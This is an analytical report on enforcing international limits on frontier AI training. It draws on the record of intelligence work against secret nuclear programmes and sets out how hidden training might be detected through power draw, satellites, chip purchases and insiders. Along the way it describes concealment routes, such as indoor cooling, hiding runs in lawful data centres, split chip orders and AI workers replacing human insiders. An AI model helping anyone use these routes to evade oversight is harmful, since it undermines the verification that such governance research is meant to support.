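# Could States Enforce Limits on Frontier AI Training? The Nuclear Record and the Falling Cost of Entry

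## What enforcing a limit on AI training would require

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to ban or license the largest AI training runs, the months-long computations that produce the most capable models, usually because they fear that companies will otherwise build systems nobody can control. Such a rule would need enforcement, because a company or government that expected to gain from a more powerful model would have a motive to train one, either in secret or in open defiance of the rule. States have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons since 1945, and their record is the best available evidence of what they could do about AI.

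### Training runs and how to measure them

The models behind today's chatbots consist of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pre-training, the first stage, a computer uses the parameters to predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Then, in post-training, developers adjust the model further so that it follows instructions, works through problems and operates software.

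The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros.

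The H100, a chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. In a real run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that maximum is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one H100 would take roughly 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s, connected by very fast links because the chips must keep exchanging results. Data centres hold many types of chip, so analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two.

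Frontier AI training's need for hardware is the main reason to think a limit could work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call verification practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips.

### The rules in December 2026

No treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The laws that mention training compute use it to determine which developers must give the authorities information and take precautions.

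The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above that threshold counts as having "high impact capabilities" and is classified as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Developers can contest the classification, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

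The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Their developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not silence whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to get permission before training. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

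The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions no consequences for companies that fall short and appears to let them choose their own evaluators, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

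Two months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, which concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. None of them caps training. The understandings between the United States and China, whose consent any worldwide limit would need, don't cap it either. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither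 side has explained how that pledge will work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### The strictest detailed proposal

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid all training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would be monitored while training. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

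A closely related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It adds a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, for post-training. Before each mid-sized run, a government would send a report and the training code to a new international agency. The run would count as approved if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, though the agency could ask for more time. It could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities.

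These ceilings are low enough that they would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly downloadable models of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training them took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. They justify the low ceilings by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The table below converts each threshold into hardware, using the 40% working figure and their 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

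| Training compute | What applies above it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Rough price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, as proposed by Scher and colleagues | 3 | $100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban, in the same proposal | 320 | $10 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk under the EU AI Act | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Safety and reporting duties in California | 32,000 | $1 billion |

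A few hundred chips are far easier to hide than 32,000, so enforcing a ban at 10^24 FLOP requires control over the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level. Governments would have to find the chips already sold, track new ones from the factory, and check what each cluster is doing. This resembles how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for uranium. The proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. Without that restriction, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

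The plan would not destroy existing chips, so a country that expelled its inspectors would already own the hardware it needed. Its creators concede that this may make breakout time, the interval between deciding to cheat and obtaining what the agreement forbids, too short. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### From finding a violation to stopping it

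Even good verification does not by itself stop anyone from breaking a limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. They would respond to open violations with diplomacy, then sanctions, then other means of disrupting the prohibited work.

Stopping a forbidden training run takes four steps. Somebody must detect it, through satellites, intercepted messages, inspectors or an informer. Somebody must judge that the evidence shows a violation, while the accused insists that the chips are only running an existing model for customers. Governments must decide to respond, knowing that they will lose money, trade or possibly lives by doing so. The response must then stop the run before it finishes, because anyone who holds a completed model can copy it in hours.

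Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of a firm judgement after detection is 0.7, the chance that governments then decide to act is 0.5, and the chance that their action works is 0.8. The chance that all four happen is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

Each step is at least 50 percent likely to work, yet the violator still succeeds more than three times in four. Equipment that detected every violation would raise the chance of stopping the violator only to 0.28, while raising the chance of a decision from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.40.

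The multiplication is correct if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Anyone who estimates the four chances separately and then multiplies them is assuming they are independent, which is doubtful, because a government determined to stop AI projects will probably spend more on spying, accept thinner evidence and respond more forcefully. If governments are determined half the time, with a chance of 0.9 at every step, and half-hearted the other half, with chances of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, the averages are still 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. But the chance of stopping a violation is 0.66 in the determined case and 0.02 in the half-hearted one, or 0.34 overall, about 1.5 times the simple product. The multiplication also counts only one try at each step, although an agency that misses a project at first may find it a few months later.

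### When the threat is enough

A limit does most of its work on those who never break it because they expect to lose by doing so. A would-be violator who weighs the odds will hold back if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that others stop or punish the violation, L is what the violator loses in that event, and G is the gain from cheating with impunity. With p at 0.22, the loss has to be about four and a half times the gain.

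Part of the loss is the gain itself, which a violator who fails must forgo. If that were the whole loss, L would equal G and the condition could not hold even with perfect detection. At p = 0.22, wasted investment and punishment must add another 3.5 times the gain. Existing penalties are far too small for that. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million under the California law, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it covers. A fine of that size may get a company to file a report on time, but it would not stop one from training a model that it expected to earn billions.

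The gain from cheating depends on what leaders believe. NPR reported that Trump has described the AI race with China as one with a winner, a loser and no "second place". For anyone who thinks this way, the gain is enormous. Scher and colleagues hold that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would endanger everyone, including its builder. A leader who came to agree with them would see no gain in cheating and would hardly need deterring. Persuasion could therefore reduce the proposal's reliance on sanctions, though it would have to reach every government and company able to train such a model.

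### Three ways to read the historical objection

One objection is that states have never exercised such power at such a scale. What that implies for AI depends on why they haven't.

The tools to enforce a limit may not exist. If no satellite, sensor or inspector can reliably distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, states will need better detection technology, and political resolve will not substitute for it. The nuclear record would support this explanation if well-funded agencies had searched hard for secret programmes and missed them for years.

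The tools may instead work, but states may have used them only on smaller problems, such as a few suspect governments and a scarce material that few plants can process. Past successes would then be weak evidence that the tools could handle hundreds of possible violators, a situation that falling training costs make more likely. The remedy would be more inspectors, analysts and money.

Or governments may have the tools and the reach, but refuse to accept what they would lose by using them. Evidence for this would be violations that they knew about and did nothing about. Trump's September 2026 comment on working with China over AI, quoted by NPR, fits this explanation: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." But that is a single remark about cooperation in general, and the nuclear record offers a far better test.

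The explanations can overlap, even within a single policy. American export controls on AI chips might fail to stop some shipments because smugglers are clever, because too few officials are available to pursue them, or because the US government wants the sales.

### Political capacity

A government that has every tool it needs may still lack political capacity, the ability to carry out a decision and keep bearing its burdens. In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann made a distinction that helps explain why. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. An ancient emperor had great despotic power and could have anyone within reach executed, but had trouble reaching people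 out of sight. A modern democracy can tax wages at source and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day, yet its leaders cannot simply expropriate their opponents. Mann called such states "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong", and judged them feeble in relation to dominant groups.

AI companies now belong among the dominant groups. The American state could surely find a large data centre in the country, because the building needs permits and a grid connection and its owner pays taxes. Ordering that owner to stop training is a different kind of act. In September 2026 the president instead signed a voluntary text alongside the executives whose companies it covers. The article *Mann, war, and cyberspace* adds that infrastructural power is reciprocal, because firms can contest a state's projects through the same channels the state uses to reach them. It also warns that infrastructural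 power can serve despotic ends in wartime, so a government frightened enough by AI might acquire powers over these companies that it lacks today.

Mann was writing about a state's power over its own society, but many of the hard cases for a training limit would be abroad. Washington's infrastructural power ends at the border. Beyond it, American officials need the local government's help, and if that government is itself the violator, they can only use pressure or force. China comes closest to the type Mann called authoritarian, which is strong in both despotic and infrastructural power. Beijing could probably halt training at its own companies faster than Washington could at American ones, and for the same reason it could more easily order a secret project and keep its participants quiet.

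## How well intelligence services have found secret nuclear programmes

A government that orders a secret project must hide it from foreign intelligence services. Archives, confessions and inspections have revealed when many secret nuclear weapons programmes began, so the historical record shows how long such projects can stay hidden.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor, and chemists then separate it from the used fuel. Enrichment plants raise the share of a rare form of uranium in the metal. Making enough fissile material for a weapon takes years and large, unusual buildings, many of which can also serve civilian power stations. In *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Bowen, Dover and Goodman note that outsiders can often locate such buildings but find it far harder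 to tell what a government intends.

### Seven cases

Most of the dates below come from Hansen (2011), a paper also titled *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*. Hansen helped write the US government's estimates on this subject, and so has first-hand knowledge of the work but may judge it leniently. The dates for Israel come mainly from the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, and those for India and Argentina from Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*.

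| Programme | Work began | Outsiders knew | What gave it away | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, first bomb | 1943 | By 1946 (project); September 1949 (bomb) | For the bomb, radioactive dust in the air | Bomb already tested |
| Israel, Dimona | 1955 | Late 1960 | Purchase of heavy water from Norway, among other clues | Two years or more into construction |
| India, first nuclear explosion | 1972 | May 1974 | The explosion | Device already tested |
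| South Africa, bomb | 1970 | July 1977 (test site); March 1993 (finished weapons) | Soviet satellite photographs; the government's own announcement | Preparing a test in 1977; six weapons built and scrapped by 1993 |
| Argentina, secret enrichment plant | 1978 | November 1983, possibly 1981 | The president's announcement | No enriched uranium until 1986 |
| Iran, enrichment and the Natanz site | Mid-1980s | 2001 (US intelligence); August 2002 (public) | Construction work; an exile group | Plant under construction |
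| Iran, Fordow | By 2007 | By September 2009 | US, British and French intelligence | Plant under construction |

The Americans knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but they underestimated how soon it would succeed. Their intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable year, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought they would never manage it. The Soviets exploded their first bomb in August 1949, and Washington found out only when an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test. During the war, Groves had also directed a successful intelligence effort against Germany's nuclear project. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that the effort against Germany went better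 because it was far more centralised.

Israel built the reactor for its nuclear weapons at Dimona, a desert site. The United States discovered it in the last months of 1960, according to the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, whom the Wilson Center quotes. Hansen writes that American intelligence was convinced of a secret weapons programme by the late 1950s, but Cohen and Burr's date is safer because they base it on declassified documents. They think that pressure on the French and Norwegian suppliers a year or two earlier might have ended the project. Finding the site did not reveal the size of the arsenal. American analysts in the 1980s estimated that Israel had 20 to 30 weapons, until Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona employee, gave a newspaper photographs and an account in 1986 that pointed to between 100 and 200.

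India's 1974 nuclear test surprised British and American intelligence, although India had hidden none of its facilities. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for British ministers, promised them "six months' warning" of a test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test. But it said India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice. In August 1972 American analysts put the odds of a test within several years at roughly even. They then watched India less closely, and in the spring of 1974 they mistook drilling at Pokhran for a search for water or oil. India exploded its device there on 18 May.

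Two mistakes lay behind this. The first was that analysts assumed India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, although Indian officials had said openly that an underground "peaceful" explosion would break no agreement. Bollfrass found that British analysts did consider the possibility but cut that judgement from the version of their assessment they sent to allies. The second was neglect, which the American post-mortem attributed to "inadequate priority against an admittedly difficult target" and to collectors who each assumed that somebody else was responsible for finding hard evidence. By that account, the agencies had tools that could have worked but made little use of them.

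US intelligence agencies did better in 1995, when they spotted new preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran and American warnings helped persuade India to call it off. Three years later, Indian engineers buried their cables, worked at night or when no satellite was overhead, and returned every vehicle to its usual place by morning. Indian officials assured American diplomats that they had no plans to test. US officials first learned of the May 1998 tests from CNN, according to RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016).

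South Africa kept its secret longest. In 1974 American analysts judged a weapons programme there unlikely, although by Hansen's account the prime minister had authorised a bomb four years earlier. In July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert that the Americans had not noticed, and Moscow asked Washington to help stop the test. South Africa cancelled the test but kept building weapons, and revealed them only after scrapping them. Hansen attributes the American failure to skilful concealment and to the low priority that American agencies gave South Africa, as they had India.

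A former Argentine official said that an American embassy attaché, prompted by satellite images, asked to see Argentina's secret enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu. The Argentines fooled the attaché by camouflaging everything and staging a false visit. The CIA later claimed to have known of the plant since 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. Bollfrass thinks Argentina probably never intended to build a bomb, so the case is better evidence about hiding a plant than about hiding a weapons programme.

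Iran's enrichment work went unnoticed for about 16 years, helped by purchases from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But the Natanz plant was still under construction when an exile group exposed it in August 2002, and in 2006 Iran was running just over 160 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The best result in the table is the detection of Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran realised that foreign services had found it and sent the IAEA a vague letter admitting that a second site existed. As Bowen and colleagues recount, the American, French and British leaders then disclosed what they knew in September 2009, by which time the services had known for years to watch Iran.

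### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment for the president, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade" if nobody stopped it. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

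Inspectors had learned the full extent of Iraq's earlier programme only after the 1991 war, so analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq a second time. Iraq barred inspectors in 1998, and the CIA had few spies of its own there, so it relied on defectors, exiles and allied services, often without being able to check who the original source was. The best-known such source was "Curve Ball", an informant run by German intelligence, because American officials used his claims at the United Nations while doubts about him remained unresolved.

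The most important physical evidence was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and several other agencies believed they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the nuclear specialists, disagreed, but accepted on other grounds that the programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the specialists about the tubes and saw evidence of only a limited effort. Senior managers let the majority overrule the dissenters. The estimate's summary was also more categorical than the full text, and senior policymakers seldom read beyond the summary.

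Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections at some 500 sites, including three dozen sites that American intelligence had suggested. They found nothing significant. This should have made everyone less confident that Iraq had weapons, but analysts who expected Iraq to hide them could take an empty building as a sign of concealment. Saddam Hussein had encouraged that reading by staying vague about whether he had weapons, partly to deter Iran.

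Hansen finds no evidence that politicians dictated the conclusions, but thinks their pressure discouraged the agencies from checking sources and assumptions thoroughly. He calls the nuclear part of the analysis "essentially correct" and says the real error was in the claims about chemical and biological weapons. That is too generous, because although Iraq had the ambition and the scientists, the agencies were wrong to say it was actively rebuilding its nuclear programme.

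The mistake also made later estimates harder to believe. President George W. Bush reportedly began to question what the agencies told him about Iran, and members of Congress asked for a new estimate. In 2007 the agencies judged that Iran had halted its work on weapon design and covert enrichment in 2003. If an intelligence service raises a false alarm about AI training, governments could likewise be slow to act on its next warning.

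### What the systematic studies found

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often intelligence agencies err, because few people investigate estimates that proved correct. Several political scientists have therefore assessed the accuracy of large sets of estimates, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) examined American intelligence on 16 of about 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that overestimates of progress were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, mainly because analysts tended to see what existing policy towards a country implied. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, by 2010 Montgomery counted nine countries out of 16 whose capabilities the Americans had overestimated. One was North Korea, where Montgomery doubted American claims of an advanced secret enrichment programme.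 In November 2010, North Korean officials told American visitors that they had built an enrichment plant and were running it, which shows how such counts can change when new facts emerge.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) reports a much better record across close to 200 American assessments of foreign governments' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Almost 80% were correct, meaning that analysts had given odds above 50% to something that then happened, or below 50% to something that didn't. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows that accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. Most of the early errors were false alarms, many of them about countries such as Canada, Italy and Japan, and the study attributes the improvement to analysts learning from them. New spy satellites are an unlikely explanation, since they concentrated on other countries.

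This average counts a correct judgement about Denmark as much as one about Israel. It also leaves out 54 assessments, about a fifth of the total, that were too vague to score. An agency can also be right that a government wants the bomb without knowing where it is building one. Analysts were right in 82% of their scorable judgements about Israel, for example, but found Dimona years late.

Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

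The studies conflict partly because they cover different countries and ask different questions. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states that had apparently tried to get the bomb, so they left out the many correct judgements that a country would not try. After reviewing Montgomery and Mount's later work and two other studies, Bowen and colleagues concluded that the United States had more often been wrong than right about *when* a country might develop a nuclear capability. Agencies seem to be fairly good at telling which governments are interested and poor at telling how soon they will succeed. Studies still disagree about whether agencies usually overestimate or underestimate programmes, and the Soviet and Iraqi cases show that they can err badly in either direction.

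Bollfrass's archival study compares what American, British and West German services told their leaders about India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, counting only full assessments that went to senior officials. Clear exaggerations were a minority, and they clustered where analysts expected an arms race. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, the Americans thought India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, two decades too early. Assessments of Argentina, whose rivalry with Brazil was mostly about prestige, did not show this pattern. The study covers only two target countries, so it can show that habitual exaggeration is not inevitable, but not how common it is elsewhere.

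The study also found that more information improved descriptions of reactors and plants but did not reliably improve judgements about intentions. In 1985 West German intelligence had an unconfirmed report that India's leading nuclear laboratory had orders to continue work on a thermonuclear bomb. The laboratory was pushing for weapons, but the prime minister personally opposed them and was probably using a review committee to hold off those who wanted them. A spy inside the laboratory might have made the agency even more likely to mistake the laboratory's aims for the prime minister's.

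The Good Authority article and the Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*, which summarises Bollfrass's wider research, both report that programmes that relied on imports were harder to judge. This is surprising, since every purchase gives a foreigner a chance to notice. British and American agencies watched Khan buy parts for Pakistan and still underestimated its progress. The supplier may see more than anyone else. West Germany had weaker spying abilities than the United States or Britain, but its nuclear trade gave it deep insight into its customers' capabilities. International inspections also helped, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants.

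### The programmes missing from the count

All these figures depend on programmes that somebody eventually found or confessed to. If South Africa's government had kept quiet in 1993, its entry in the table might have ended with a cancelled test. A programme that nobody ever discovered can't appear in the table, so the delays shown are probably too short. The accuracy scores have the same weakness, because a verdict of "no programme" counts as right until someone finds one. Still, probably few programmes have stayed secret for good. Reactors and bombs last for decades, which gives defectors and new governments plenty of time to expose them, and a state that wants to deter its enemies has a reason to tell them what it has.

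Other omissions make intelligence look worse than it was. Lists of famous cases rarely include programmes caught early, because these produce no test and no scandal. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) describes how the White House acted on the first signs of weapons work in Taiwan, and almost immediately when evidence about South Korea emerged in the late 1970s. Neither country got the bomb. The lists also cannot include governments that never started a programme because they expected to be caught.

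### How much warning there was

The useful warning is the time between discovery and the first weapon. The Americans had about three years in the Soviet case, though they thought they had seven. Historians usually date Israel's first weapons to 1966 or 1967, about six years after Dimona was discovered. South Africa completed its first device about two years after the Soviet satellite passed over. India gave no warning of its test, and Iran still had no bomb 20 years after Natanz was exposed. Theaworning time was therefore roughly two to six years in the cases where a warning came and a weapon followed.

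Frontier training runs last months. Nuclear programmes moved slowly enough to give intelligence services several chances, so an agency that missed the first five years could still succeed in the sixth. In the table, the delays between the start of work and the first good evidence were roughly 3, 5, 2, 7, 5, 16 and 2 years, with a median of five. If a hidden project faced the same chance of discovery at every moment, and half of all projects came to light within five years, the chance of finding one within *t* years would be

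1 − 2^(−*t*/5).

For a run of 90 days, the chance of detection is about 3%. If the violator first had to spend two years building a data centre, it would be about 27%. The real odds could differ greatly, since a data centre and an enrichment plant give off different signals and agencies would search harder for something they feared. But in this calculation, most of the chance of detection comes from the construction period, which a state that already owns a large, lawful data centre could skip.

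## What would reveal a hidden AI training project

AI training releases nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet bomb test. Outsiders would have to notice the building that holds the chips, the electricity and money it uses, or the people who work there. How easy these are to notice depends mostly on the size of the project.

### How much power a hidden run would need

Counting its share of the servers, cooling and other overhead, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts. A project with 30,000 of them could reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in 96 days. It would draw

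30,000 × 1.4 kW = 42,000 kW, or 42 megawatts (MW).

Real sites use about as much power per chip. Colossus, a data centre Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 200,000 chips and a planned supply of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The hidden project's 42 MW would be small by the AI industry's standards. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in operation, had 946 MW for its computing equipment alone, more than twenty times as much. The project wouldn't stand out among factories either. A steelworks that melts a million tonnes of scrap a year in electric furnaces, at roughly 450 kilowatt-hours a tonne, averages about 51 MW, and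 a large aluminium smelter uses several hundred.

At the much lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, a 90-day training run that broke the limit would draw only about 450 kilowatts, roughly as much as two supermarkets and too little to identify by satellite.

### What satellites can see

Anyone can buy satellite photographs for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The Federation of American Scientists study found that at a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can see a data centre's large, pale roof, the transformers in its substation, its rows of backup generators and the round fans on its cooling towers. A warehouse may have a similar roof, but it is surrounded by lorries and loading areas instead of this equipment. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Our 42 MW project falls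 just below that range.

One of its two case studies follows a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2024, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project, a satellite image showed two fenced construction yards but did not reveal their purpose. Khazna said in its announcement that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company first promised to open in the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. Satellite images can therefore confirm or contradict a developer's claims about a site whose location is known.

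The other case study, on Colossus, shows how analysts estimate a site's capacity. They count the cooling units, work out how much heat these could remove, and infer how much power the chips use. Epoch AI's method gave a wide range, 200 to 500 MW, which includes the planned 300 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that real cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, depending on fan speed. An error of that size would put our 42 MW site between 21 and 84 MW, equivalent to 15,000 to 60,000 H100s.

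Analysts have also used these methods on sites in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The owners of these sites were not trying to hide them, so analysts could use press releases, permits and news reports to work out where to look. The Federation of American Scientists study says that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centres without such leads, and Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure ones, especially below 100 MW. A developer who wanted secrecy could put the cooling equipment and substation indoors, as some ordinary data centres already do, or move into an existing factory, as xAI did in Memphis. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images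 reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building. The Federation study acknowledges that cameras cannot see through the roof, but says the images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity.

Heat may show whether a finished building is running, which photographs do not. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so our project would release about 42 MW of it, and infrared satellites can look for warm roofs and cooling equipment. But steelworks and smelters are hot too, and a data centre beside a large river could send its heat into the water, where it would soon be too diluted to notice.

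Satellites would not help detect forbidden training that a state ran inside a lawful gigawatt data centre, because 42 MW used for training would look the same from above as 42 MW used for chatbot traffic.

### Electricity bills and shopping lists

The company that supplies a site's electricity knows how much it uses, so a government looking for a secret project on its own territory could ask the supplier. In Memphis, the public utility announced how much power xAI's Colossus data centre was receiving and how much more xAI had requested. A foreign government would have to steal such records or estimate the supply from visible equipment. The size of a third substation at Colossus suggested about 150 MW, which matched the utility's statement. Running day and night distinguishes data centres from most factories, but not from aluminium smelters.

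An operator could avoid the grid by generating its own power, but gas turbines create other evidence, such as their exhaust stacks and fuel supply. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 turbines at Colossus, although xAI had permission for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite photograph from October showed 12. This is the best example so far of overhead pictures showing that an AI company broke a rule. But it depended on a flight over the site, which a government with a secret project would not allow.

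Purchases can reveal a project before it uses any power. Thirty thousand H100s would cost about $940 million at 2025 prices, and the buyer would also need transformers, generators, cooling equipment and network cables. Chipmakers and their distributors see the orders, banks see the payments, and customs officers see some of the shipments. A private company would have trouble keeping a billion-dollar purchase from its auditors, but a large state could hide it in its defence budget.

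Researchers without access to secret intelligence have found specific evidence of such purchases. Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named Nvidia products that American rules forbade selling to China, and military buyers had published some of these notices through official channels. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts.

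A 30,000-chip project would need over 500 times as many chips as C4ADS found in those contracts. A buyer could make so large an order harder to notice by splitting it among many intermediaries. The order would also be less than 5% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). And a purchase shows who has the chips but not what they will be used for, since a university might want 56 of them for weather forecasting.

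Shortages are a weaker clue. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that recommends watching the waiting times for Chinese generators and transformers, because an unexplained increase might mean China is diverting the equipment to its own data centres. But the worldwide building boom also lengthens these waiting times.

### People and messages

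In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Today anyone with a database of papers and conference programmes could look for AI researchers who suddenly stop appearing in it. Rival companies and recruiters would probably notice first, because they follow these researchers. This method could reveal a project at a site of any size, provided its staff were well known. But leading AI companies already keep much of their research private for commercial reasons, so a researcher who stops publishing has most likely just changed jobs.

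Construction involves far more people. Gizmodo's *Coming Soon From the People Behind ICE Detention Camps* reports on a camp for over 1,000 workers who will build a 1.6 GW data centre in Texas. A 42 MW site might need a few hundred. Neighbours and local journalists could notice them, but the workers might believe they were building an ordinary data centre.

The most valuable witnesses are those who know what the chips are doing. Suppose *n* people know, each has a chance *q* of telling an outsider in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them talks is

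1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one person reveals the secret in a given year, is one in a thousand. A secret shared by 500 people then has a 39% chance of getting out within a year, while one shared by 50 has a 5% chance. The number of people who must know may be falling. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers could make it much easier to keep a large engineering project secret, and asks whether the remaining human employees could still raise the alarm. People outside the project would also have to believe them. Vanunu brought photographs out of Dimona, but Curve Ball, whose handlers thought he was an insider, told false stories about Iraq.

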